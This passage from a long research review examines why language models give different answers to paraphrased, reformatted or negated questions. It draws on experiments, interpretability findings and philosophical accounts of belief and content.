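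In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026), Nguyen and Salim repeated the task with 18 expressions in place of "believe". They tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on 500 true and 500 false claims. The gap in the table is accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones, averaged over the models.

| Expression | Gap |
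|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that" | +50 points |
| "I am certain that" | +49 points |
| "I believe that" | +28 points |
| "I seriously doubt that" | −14 points |

The largest gap may exaggerate the problem. "Remember" normally implies truth, so someone who is wrong about having met the mayor doesn't remember meeting the mayor, however vaguely. "No" is therefore a defensible answer. This reasoning doesn't apply to "believe", because people can believe things that are false.

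Nguyen and Salim argue that the models often check whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. This would also explain why the gap reverses for "seriously doubt". If X is true, there is no factual reason to doubt it, so a model that checks the facts answers "no".

In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 42.9% of responses mainly checked the facts. When the claim was false, these responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. This doesn't prove that checking caused the errors, since some prompts may have encouraged both. Nguyen and Salim therefore added instructions that either required or forbade fact-checking. The table shows the models' average accuracy on false claims.

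| Expression | No added instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

A single instruction removed much of the failure, so the models can often report a false belief correctly when it is clear that they should. Nguyen and Salim also reduced the models' attention to the claim while they answered. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and barely affected its ability to judge whether the claims were true. The other nine models showed little or no consistent benefit. The study didn't include closed commercial models, which may behave differently.

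Fact-checking could also affect the results of a substitution test. Suppose someone tells a model that Lois doesn't know Clark Kent is Superman, then asks whether she believes that Clark Kent can fly. The model may answer "yes" because it checks whether Clark Kent can fly and finds that he can. A model that treats the two names as interchangeable will also answer "yes". Repeating the question with an instruction not to fact-check would help to separate the two causes.

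## Why does wording affect the answer, and can training prevent it?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for answers that change with the wording. A model may lean only slightly towards one answer, so a small change in the prompt can switch it to another. It may do better with wordings that were common in its training text. Or it may have stored a fact that some wordings fail to retrieve. More than one explanation can apply to the same question, but they lead to different predictions about which answers will change and what training can fix.

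### Near ties

Suppose a model is choosing between two answers. Let *m* be its average leaning towards the first one, and suppose that each wording adds a random amount to that leaning, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. The model gives the first answer when the total is above zero. If the random amounts follow a normal distribution, the chance of this is

*p* = Φ(*m* ÷ *s*)

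where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For two paraphrases with independent noise,

chance of different answers = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

| Leaning ÷ spread of the noise | Chance of the favoured answer | Chance that two paraphrases disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 66% | 45% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

If this account is right, a model's confidence should predict which of its answers are stable. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ProSA* with three open models and 12 prompt templates for each question in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. The models were most confident on questions where the template had little or no effect on whether they answered correctly, and less confident where it had more effect.

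*When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested even smaller changes, using eight formats that differed only in the capitalization of labels such as "Question:" and the spaces around them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between confidence and giving the same answer in all eight formats was between 0.30 and 0.67 in 13 of 17 combinations of task and prompting method. This correlation is moderate, so even confident answers sometimes change with the format.

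The formatting effects had little pattern, as expected of noise. Each of the three changes caused about the same amount of inconsistency on average. Which one caused the most varied with the model, the task and the prompting method, and the ranking in one setting hardly predicted the ranking in another (average correlations of 0.14 to 0.18). Formatting affects people less. Of three people who answered true-or-false questions in all eight formats, two were inconsistent on at most 1.3% of them. The third was inconsistent on 16.3%, but on even more (23.8%) when the format stayed the same, so formatting was probably not the cause. GPT-4o was inconsistent on 6% of the same questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 10%.

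Higher confidence is associated with fewer errors under paraphrase but more under negation. Yoon and colleagues found that open models were more likely to repeat their original answer to a negated question if they had been confident in it. This is consistent with the near-tie model. A paraphrase should only add noise to a language model's leaning toward an answer, whereas "not" should reverse that leaning. If "not" has too weak an effect, a strong leaning survives.

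Agreement between repeated answers is a poor measure of how strongly a model leans toward an answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* describes 995 questions that a Qwen-3 model with 30 billion weights answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context to the prompts, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, lowered accuracy to 33.8%. The 30 matching answers showed only that the model's leaning was large compared with the randomness in how it picks tokens. However, a misleading claim pushes a model much harder than a paraphrase does, so the result doesn't show that rewording would have changed these answers.

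### Common and rare wordings

The near-tie account doesn't explain why a particular wording pushes a model in a particular direction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argue in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that systems trained to predict text should do better when the text involved is probable, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was probable and 13% of the time when it was improbable.

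A paraphrase changes the question but not the right answer, so the low probability of an answer can't directly explain why a model's response changes. It may contribute indirectly, if an improbable answer starts with a smaller lead over the alternatives. The probability of the input is more relevant, but it had less effect. GPT-4 encoded likely sentences correctly 21% of the time and unlikely ones 11% of the time. On three other tasks, such as reversing a list of words, the probability of the input had no significant effect on GPT-4. It had a large effect when the task was to give a public figure's birthday, where GPT-4 was right for 99% of the most frequently mentioned figures and 23% of the least mentioned, but in that task the input is rare because of the person named, not the wording.

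*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, both with simpler, more common words and with more complex, rarer ones. They scored each version by the geometric mean of its words' frequencies and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each problem. Three annotators compared these two versions with the original, and the researchers kept only the problems for which all three agreed that every version had the same meaning. This left about 740 of 1,319 problems.

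| Model | Accuracy, rare wording | Accuracy, common wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |

Lu and colleagues report that whenever a model solved the rare version, it also solved the common one. Noise alone would have produced some flips in the other direction, so this is good evidence that common wordings are easier. However, the complete absence of such flips is suspicious, since Faghih and colleagues found flips in both directions. The scores Lu and colleagues report are also low. Phi-4, a far smaller model than DeepSeek-V3, solved 93.4% of GSM8K in its original wording when Thakur and colleagues tested it, so something in Lu and colleagues' set-up may have made the problems harder for every model.

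The experiment also can't separate the effect of rare words from that of complex ones, because the rewriting instructions asked for both. A score built from single words ignores their order, so it can't explain why an answer might change when someone moves a clause or switches to the passive.

### Facts that some wordings fail to reach

The reversal curse is the clearest case of a stored fact that a model can't retrieve. It is harder to establish whether ordinary paraphrases cause the same problem.

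McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. Both did much better when the prompt began by saying that the task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, although the instruction already contained everything they needed. Mentioning temperature seems to have helped the models use an ability, or memorised conversions, that they didn't use when given only the arithmetic. Memorised conversions are the less likely explanation because the inputs were numbers above 500 that weren't multiples of 10. However, the models also improved when the prompt began with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which adds no information. That sentence helped less than the one about temperature, so retrieval may explain the additional improvement from mentioning temperature, but not all of the improvement.

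If failed retrieval causes most flips, putting the fact in the prompt should prevent most of them. Kang and colleagues tested this with science questions that each depend on two facts, supplying one of the two. The share of questions answered inconsistently across formats, which differed in spacing and capitals, fell only from 9% to 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5% to 3% for GPT-4o, while accuracy rose by 9 and 4 points respectively. Most of the inconsistency in that test must have had another cause, though changes in spacing and capitals are less likely than a paraphrase to obstruct retrieval.

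### Wordings that are hard for many models

If wording added only noise specific to each model, the paraphrases that cause one model to answer wrongly would be no harder than average for another. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) produced evidence on this by training a small model to write difficult paraphrases. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. A paraphrase earned a reward for differing from the other candidates and for causing a second model, Qwen2.5 3B, to answer wrongly. It earned nothing if DeepSeek-V3 judged that the meaning had changed.

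The paraphrases also caused errors in models that had played no part in the training. When TruthfulQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original wording were paraphrased once, it got 55% wrong with the trained writer's paraphrases and 34% wrong with the untrained writer's. Much of that gap arises because only paraphrases that pass a meaning check can count as causing an error, and 87% of the trained writer's paraphrases passed, compared with 65% of the untrained writer's. Among valid paraphrases, the error rates are about 63% for the trained writer and 53% for the untrained one. Some wordings are therefore probably harder for several models, but the difference is modest and rests on 247 questions.

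The trained writer may also have learned to change the meaning of questions in ways the judge missed, but GPT-5's results limit how common this can be. A question whose meaning had changed should usually have caused GPT-5 to err too, yet the same writer's paraphrases caused errors on only 6.2% of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a set of questions about single facts, the rate for GPT-5 was 9.9%, and at least one of five paraphrases caused an error on 26% of questions.

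Yu and colleagues compared the paraphrases that caused errors with those that didn't, and found them similar in length and grammatical complexity. They didn't compare word frequency, which would have tested the frequency account.

### Where paraphrases converge and part again

A model could answer two wordings of a question differently because it represents them differently, or because it represents them alike but then processes them differently. Translation is a drastic kind of rewording, and Anthropic studied its effects inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and broke its activity down into features, which are patterns that each respond to a recognisable concept.

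Of the 27 features in the multilingual part of the computation, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. This shows that the shared features help produce the answer, though the researchers had to make the new features six times stronger than normal. The sharing was also incomplete, since only 10 of the 27 features had enough influence to appear in the researchers' simplified diagrams for all three prompts.

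In longer passages, translations shared the most features in the middle layers and the fewest at the beginning and end. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) similarly measured low similarity between paraphrases in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models develop shared representations even when no language dominates their training, and that a small set of features in the final layers controls the output language.

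A model may need to read some text before its representations of equivalent inputs converge. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) compared English paragraphs with their French translations and found that the last sentences shared more features than the first. One-line questions, which are common in tests of paraphrasing, may therefore give a model little chance to build a shared representation.

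A model's internal state can also point to the same answer for two wordings before the model gives different answers. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced five wordings of a counting instruction through Llama 3.2 3B. Just before layer 26, the model's internal state pointed to the correct answer, 10, for both the original wording and one that asked "how many". The model then answered 14 to the original and 10 to the "how many" version. Yu and colleagues describe a similar case in which a question and its paraphrase diverged in the late layers, one moving towards the right answer and the other towards a wrong one. Both are single examples from small models.

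Kang and colleagues have broader evidence, but it points to an earlier stage. The further apart Llama 3.1 8B's representations of two formats were, the more often its answers differed, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.64 in the most predictive layers. The link was strongest in the middle layers, where paraphrases are most alike, so the differences that remain there seem to matter. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model fails to separate form from meaning. They didn't test whether altering the representations would change the answers, so something else could cause both the distance and the differing answers.

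They also found that a simple classifier could identify the format from the model's final layer with over 99% accuracy. This is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems, because the format changes also applied to the model's reply, which had to begin with "Answer" in some versions and "ANSWER" in others. The model therefore had to keep track of the format to follow the instructions.

### Training on paraphrases

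Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to restate a question, write a paraphrase of it and check that the answer stayed the same. The test measured each model's accuracy on three wordings of a multiple-choice question, with the options in eight different orders. Choi reports consistency on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts back into the average standard deviation between wordings, so lower is better.

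| Model | Subject | Spread between wordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 22.0 → 16.2 points | 78.1% → 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 26.4 → 20.1 points | 73.8% → 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 15.8 → 13.8 points | 69.7% → 73.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 15.1 → 16.3 points | 34.4% → 40.5% |
| Qwen-3 4B | General knowledge | 13.9 → 13.2 points | 80.2% → 82.1% |
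| Qwen-3 4B | Mathematics | 4.5 → 3.5 points | 94.2% → 95.1% |

Llama's large gains come partly from how Choi chose the questions. The benchmark contains only questions on which the original Llama 3.1 8B got every ordering right for one or two of the three wordings. Almost any change to the model, even a useless one, would make it look more consistent on questions chosen because it was inconsistent on them. The results for Mistral and Qwen-3 are a fairer guide, and they are small and mixed. The test paraphrases also came from the same two models as the training paraphrases, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains carry over to other kinds of rewording.

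Kang and colleagues tested this for formatting, and the gains did not carry over to new formats. After training on all eight formats, Llama 3.1 8B's average inconsistency fell on new questions in those formats, though it fell in only 6 of 13 combinations of task and prompting method and rose in 4. They then tried 32 new formats on CommonsenseQA questions the model had seen in training. Accuracy rose from 76% to 92%, but inconsistency rose from 18% to 21%.

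Yu and colleagues' paraphrases gave better results as training material. The researchers trained Qwen-3 8B on difficult paraphrases from SimpleQuestions, then tested it on up to eight paraphrases of each question, using several paraphrase writers and a second benchmark, PopQA.

| Test questions | Paraphrase writer | Right on every paraphrase | Average accuracy | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
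| SimpleQuestions | Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% → 16.9% | 21.2% → 26.4% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 21.6% → 26.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| PopQA | Hallucination-R1 | 3.8% → 8.1% | 14.3% → 17.0% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1% → 10.6% | 15.9% → 17.9% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

The improvement also appeared with a new paraphrase writer and, to a smaller degree, on new questions. But all the tests used ordinary paraphrases of short factual questions. Yu and colleagues also didn't compare their training with training on easy paraphrases, so the benefit may come from training on paraphrases in general rather than on difficult ones.

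The last column helps distinguish the explanations. If training had only made stored facts easier to reach, the share of questions with at least one right answer should have stayed the same or risen, but it fell in every test. Stronger leanings toward particular answers would explain both this fall and the rise in average accuracy, because they remove occasional lucky answers as well as occasional slips. Better retrieval may still have contributed to the rise.

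### Training on a fact's neighbours

A model that has learned a fact in isolation may hold it less firmly than one that also knows related facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* tests this idea with about eight neighbouring questions for each fact. If a fact concerns who held an office, the neighbours might cover that person's career. The score for a fact is

share of correct answers to the main question × geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours

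The main comparison used only facts that the models answered correctly every time when sampled repeatedly. When other speakers in the prompt gave or hinted at a wrong answer, Qwen2.5 32B lost 16.0% of its accuracy on the facts with the highest scores and 25.7% on those with the lowest. The three other models showed similar gaps.

The study then trained Qwen2.5 32B on 100 facts it had got wrong. One version learned from paraphrases of each fact and its answer. A second version started from the first and added structure-aware training. In this stage, a fixed copy of the model answered the bare question, and another copy learned to produce the same probabilities when related or irrelevant text came before the question.

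| Training | Accuracy on the plain question | Average accuracy with misleading context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Paraphrases of the fact | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Questions based on supporting evidence | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Structure-aware training | 93.0% | 60.6% |

Training on paraphrases taught the model the facts, but misleading context could still change its answers. Structure-aware training made its answers much more resistant to such context, which is unsurprising because it directly rewarded the model for giving the same answer whatever text came first. The test didn't include new paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether this training also reduces changes in the answer caused by wording.

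### Reasoning before answering

Writing out reasoning might strengthen a model's weak preference for an answer, but it also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Kang and colleagues measured the share of questions that a model answered differently in at least two of the eight formats.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, direct answer | Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | GPT-4o, direct answer | GPT-4o, with reasoning |
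|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 10% | 25% | 7% | 8% |
| Science (QASC) | 9% | 19% | 5% | 6% |
| True-or-false facts | 10% | 26% | 6% | 5% |

Reasoning made Llama, the smaller model, much less consistent but hardly affected GPT-4o. Taking the most common of ten reasoned answers lowered Llama's inconsistency to 16–20%, still higher than when it answered directly. The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of question. When Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen-3, reasoning helped on school arithmetic, which a model can work out, but mostly hurt on SimpleQA, which depends on recall.

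Reasoning also had mixed effects on resistance to misleading context. On facts with low neighbour scores, it increased Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy loss from 25.7% to 31.6%. Asking a model to reconsider its first answer worked better, cutting Qwen-3's loss on such facts from 28.8% to 16.0%.

Training a model to reason doesn't remove the influence of probability either. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 from September 2024. It did better than previous models on many tasks, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens on unlikely sentences. Current reasoning models may differ.

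### Differences that should change the answer

A model trained to give matching answers can do so by making its answers depend less on the question. BERT-base's accuracy collapsed in this way when Elazar and colleagues trained it on their consistency term alone. Later methods avoid this collapse by also training on correct answers, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.3 points in mathematics after Choi's training, which may be a mild form of the same problem.

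Structure-aware training carries a related risk. *Illusions of Confidence?* acknowledges that the method could make a model hold on to false information despite evidence that would correct it. In the paper's tests, the added context is either false or irrelevant, so a model could ignore it entirely without losing accuracy. But a user who corrects a real mistake also supplies context that conflicts with what the model has learned, and the paper doesn't test whether trained models still accept valid corrections.

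Under the near-tie model, training on paraphrases could make negation errors more common. If such training works by strengthening a language model's leanings toward particular answers, it should reduce flips between paraphrases but also make it harder for "not" to overturn an answer. Choi and Yu and colleagues scored their trained models on questions whose answers should stay the same, so their results can't show whether this happens. A direct test would be to ask the same models negated questions before and after training.

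Some evidence suggests that models can become more consistent and still respond to changes that matter. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes a family of models trained to give probabilities for decisions. The larger models gave more consistent probabilities across related versions of a question. When the researchers removed a piece of supporting evidence, the probability of the supported answer fell in 90–97% of cases at every model size, by an average of 0.29 to 0.61. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an irrelevant paragraph changed it by less than 0.015 on average. But removing evidence changes a prompt far more visibly than adding "not", so these models could still overlook a negation.

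## Which grain of meaning do the answers fit?

A model may change its answer when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, yet answer "Madrid" whether or not the question contains "not". The first failure alone would suggest that the model uses a finer standard of sameness in meaning than people do, and the second alone would suggest a coarser one, so the two together are harder to explain.

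### The argument from failures in both directions

A standard of sameness fits a model's answers if the model does two things. It gives matching answers to questions that the standard counts as the same, and it gives different answers to questions that the standard counts as different and that have different correct answers. The argument then has three steps:

1. Models sometimes give conflicting answers to two wordings that share their structure, concepts and intension. In these cases their answers divide questions more finely than any of those standards, and more finely than truth value.
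2. Models sometimes give the same answer to a question and its negation. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is false, so even truth value separates the two. In these cases the answers divide questions more coarsely than truth value, and so more coarsely than every finer standard.
3. Therefore no standard from truth value to exact wording fits the answers.

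The cases where models give the same answer to a question and its negation are enough to rule out all four standards. We also can't explain those cases by supposing that models sort questions by topic and ignore negation, because such a model would answer every paraphrase alike, and these models sometimes change their answers when a question is paraphrased.

The argument works only if the same model shows both failures. BERT-large and Llama 3.1 8B each showed both, though in separate experiments. But when Gu and Chen tested both kinds of rewording on the same families of questions, GPT-5.4 made few errors on either the passive voice or a single negation. The argument therefore applies only to some models on some questions.

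### From answers to content

The conclusion is about answers. A conclusion about content, meaning what a model's internal states represent, needs two more assumptions, and both are doubtful.

A changed answer may not show a change in content. A model may have one stable state that its answers express unreliably, just as a bathroom scale with a sticky dial can show two readings for the same weight.

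The other assumption is that a repeated answer shows that the model treats two propositions as one. Taken literally, "Madrid" in reply to the plain question means that Madrid is the capital, and in reply to the negated question it means that Madrid isn't. A model that gives both replies has contradicted itself or misread a question, which is different from failing to distinguish the two claims. Evidence from inside the models also counts against this assumption. When Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer, "not" still changed its internal computation in the usual direction, but less strongly.

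The answers are compatible with at least five accounts of what content the models have. The models may track surface form, or they may track truth conditions but express them unreliably. Their content may be as fine-grained as that of human belief. They may hold information that only some prompts elicit, or they may have no determinate content at all.

### Surface form

If a model responded mainly to wording, that would explain both why it changes its answer when a paraphrase replaces many words and why it fails to change its answer when a negation adds only one.

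Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tested how far GPT-3.5's answers depend on form. They took their idea from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. Ohmer and colleagues treat different wordings and languages as different senses of one task, which they admit is a loose use of "sense".

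They asked the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to paraphrase questions in English and translate them into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. They then asked the same model both the original and the new version of each question and compared the answers. Because the model wrote the new versions itself, it is harder to object that only the experimenters considered the two versions equivalent. The temperature was low but not zero (0.2), so they also asked the identical English question twice as a baseline. The last four columns of the table show how often the two answers agreed.

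| Questions | Accuracy in English | Identical repeat | English paraphrase | German | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements, from position in the periodic table | 37.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| Olympic medallists, 100 metres | 55.4% | 90.5% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 83.8% |
| Olympic medallists, downhill skiing | 37.6% | 88.9% | 61.5% | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| Writers' years of birth | 76.2% | 87.1% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |
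| Cities of company headquarters | 78.2% | 97.4% | 91.2% | 89.4% | 84.8% |

Changing the wording or the language lowered agreement in every row. Accuracy hardly changed, so most of the changes in answers cancelled out, as in other paraphrase tests. Ohmer and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding depends on form.

Some of the figures are based on little evidence. Each row uses one paraphrase of one template, so the 61.5% for downhill skiing comes from one rewording applied to 117 questions. The scoring also counted some spelling variants, such as "Valeriy Borzov" and "Valeri Borzov", as disagreements.

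In another of their tests, which involved judging whether one sentence entails another, agreement fell from 96.0% for identical repeats to 56.3% for paraphrases. But when GPT-3.5 paraphrased the instructions, it changed "entails" to "supports", a weaker relation. Agreement was 64.0% with only the instructions paraphrased and 86.7% with only the sentences to be judged paraphrased. Most of the drop therefore came from instructions that described a different task.

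Poor translation explains less of the inconsistency. Agreement hardly changed when Ohmer and colleagues kept only the best translations, and it fell in six of seven comparisons when they replaced the model's translations of the test material with professional ones.

The German results also contain evidence against the surface-form reading. GPT-3.5 got 35.0% of the German downhill questions right, but its English and German answers agreed on 76.9%. It must therefore have given the same wrong name in both languages on at least 41.9% of the questions, even though the two versions share few words. Ohmer and colleagues regard shared errors as better evidence of shared meaning than shared correct answers, because a model could learn a correct answer separately from English and German texts. A habit of naming the most famous skiers could produce some of the agreement, but the model would need to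 have that habit in both languages.

Comparing paraphrase with negation also gives evidence against the surface-form reading, at least for stronger models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 48% and 60% of their answers when a question gained a "not". Under paraphrase, GPT-4.1's most common grade differed from its original grade on only 14% of SimpleQA questions, although the paraphrases replaced many more words. If shared words determined the answers, paraphrase should have had the larger effect. The models and questions differ, so only the large gap matters. The surface-form reading fits Llama 3.1 8B better, because negation changed a smaller share of its answers than paraphrase spoiled.

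A direct test would hold the number of changed words constant. "What is now the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" each add one word to the plain question. If "not" changed far more answers than "now", word overlap could not explain the difference. If the explanation were that models give "not" special weight, that would be a step towards saying that they respond to its meaning.

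### Truth conditions, unreliably expressed

A single stable state can produce both failures. Suppose a model has a fixed leaning towards "Madrid" and each wording adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as in the near-tie account. Suppose also that adding "not" always lowers the leaning by 1.5, however strong the leaning is.

| Leaning towards the original answer | Two paraphrases disagree | Original answer survives "not" |
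|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% | 14% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 4% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 93% |

The value 1.5 is arbitrary, but any fixed value gives the same pattern. Paraphrase changes the model's low-confidence answers, and negation fails to change its high-confidence ones. This account fits Yoon and colleagues' results on confidence and Smolin and Wilder's on hidden degrees of belief.

If a model's answers reflect a stable leaning with noise, the answers that flip most under paraphrase should also flip most easily when "not" is added to the question. Researchers could test this by giving a model paraphrases and negations of the same questions. The account could not explain answers that flipped under paraphrase but stayed the same under negation.

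The main difficulty is that many errors are systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's moral judgements, for example, depended heavily on whether endorsing an act meant saying "yes". Almost any pattern of answers, including this one, could be called an unreliable expression of a stable view, so the claim that a stable view exists needs evidence other than the answers.

Researchers have looked for such a state with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model treats a sentence as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" in tests that contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40%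 and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently found a property, such as being easy to verify online, that goes along with truth in sentences without negations.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the state is missing, because a better probe might find it. But the reading would be hard to defend if repeated searches found no internal state that stays the same under paraphrase, reverses when "not" is added, and changes the answers to all wordings when researchers alter it. In Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing shared features changed the answer in three languages, which meets part of the last condition.

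### Content as fine as human belief

Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, which suggests that human belief is hyperintensional. If a model's content is hyperintensional too, some of its changed answers are no more of a defect than hers would be. They show that the model represents one thing in two ways and hasn't connected them.

This reading explains some flips, but at least one of two conflicting answers to a factual question is still wrong. It covers only flips between wordings that present their subject differently. It doesn't explain why even GPT-4o sometimes changed its answer when only spacing and capitalization changed, since no theory of meaning distinguishes "Question:" from "QUESTION:".

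Negation is an even greater problem. Hyperintensional standards make more distinctions than intension does, and every such standard separates a sentence from its negation. Very fine-grained content should therefore make the two easier, not harder, for a model to tell apart.

Rewording also affects people less than this reading suggests. In the rating experiment by Subasic and colleagues, the models must have been responding to something that made little difference to people.

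Writing a paraphrase on request is weaker evidence that a model can recognise equivalence than correctly judging that two sentences mean the same. This weakens a further objection based on the design used by Ohmer and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 wrote the alternative versions and so should have been able to recognise them as equivalent. On a benchmark of sentence pairs with similar words, GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether the sentences meant the same only 75.6% of the time, where guessing would get about half right.

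Telling the model that two descriptions refer to the same thing would be a better test. Once Lois learns that Clark Kent is Superman, her answers about the two should agree. If a model's answers still differ when the prompt states the equivalence, different ways of thinking of the same thing can't be the whole cause.

### Fragmented information

The philosopher Andy Egan describes a woman named Lucille who has seen *The Sound of Music*. She says she doesn't know the name of the youngest von Trapp child when asked for it, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". Both answers depend on the same piece of information, but she can access it only when asked the second question.

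Egan argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that no single set of beliefs explains both of Lucille's replies. We can't explain her "I don't know" if she believes the child is called Gretl, or her confident "yes" if she has no view.

Allowing the set to be inconsistent doesn't help. Egan takes an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that the railway in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. In Egan's version of the case, Lewis points north along the tracks when he is on the train and north across the street when he is on Nassau Street. Each habit fits a consistent map, and he uses different maps in different places rather than acting on all three beliefs at once.

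A fragmented model of belief therefore pairs each body of information with the conditions under which it guides behaviour. GPT-4's knowledge of Tom Cruise's family, as Berglund and colleagues found it, would look like this:

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| The prompt names Tom Cruise | His mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| The prompt names Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Nothing about her son |

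The reversal curse is the best evidence for this reading, because the direction of the question predicts which facts a model will fail to retrieve. Ohmer and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect across languages. When they asked GPT-3.5 about Dutch writers in Dutch, its accuracy was almost 4 points higher than its average for those writers across all versions of the question. Every language showed some advantage on its own writers and companies, except Italian on writers. A fact that the model learned mainly from Dutch text seems somewhat easier for it to retrieve in Dutch.

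Fragments can also be active at the same time. Egan describes a chess player who plays shrewdly while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice about strategy. Similarly, Elkins and Chun found moral judgements in which a model's decision conflicted with its reasons.

Negation fits less easily. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" has obviously retrieved the fact that Madrid is the capital, but it hasn't used its knowledge of what "not" requires. Egan also describes a similar case, in which a friend's television goes dark in a power cut and the friend goes upstairs to check email on a desktop computer. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity but didn't apply that knowledge.

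If every prompt may have its own fragment, fragmentation can explain any set of answers, but the explanation only restates the answers in more complicated terms. Egan recognises this danger and argues that there must be some pattern of behaviour that would make it wrong to explain a subject's actions by fragmented beliefs.

One such pattern would be wording effects that don't carry over from one case to another. Researchers could use half of a set of facts to learn which wordings give access to which kinds of fact, then predict the answers for the other half. If these predictions were no better than ones based on each wording's average accuracy, the fragments would explain nothing. The order of names would probably pass this test, at least for facts that a model was trained on in only one order. Spacing and capital letters would probably fail it, since Kang and colleagues found that the most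 disruptive format in one setting hardly predicted the most disruptive one in another.

### How much consistency belief requires

The readings so far assume that models' answers express some underlying content, and some describe that content as belief. Philosophers who study language models disagree about how inconsistent a system can be before it no longer makes sense to say it has beliefs.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) treats consistency as a norm for beliefs, not a requirement for having them. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational but still has beliefs. No norm of rationality applies to a toaster, so it can't be irrational.

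On their view, a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false makes it defective. The internal states of a pretrained model have a different job, which is to help predict text. Its training text contradicts itself, so a pretrained model that does the same may be doing its job well. If developers then train the model to be truthful, for example by having people reward true answers, its states can acquire truth as a standard. The norm of consistency then applies, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. (Hofweber and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the states represent something in the first place.)

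They also define a model's credence, or degree of belief, in a proposition *p*:

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) ÷ (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

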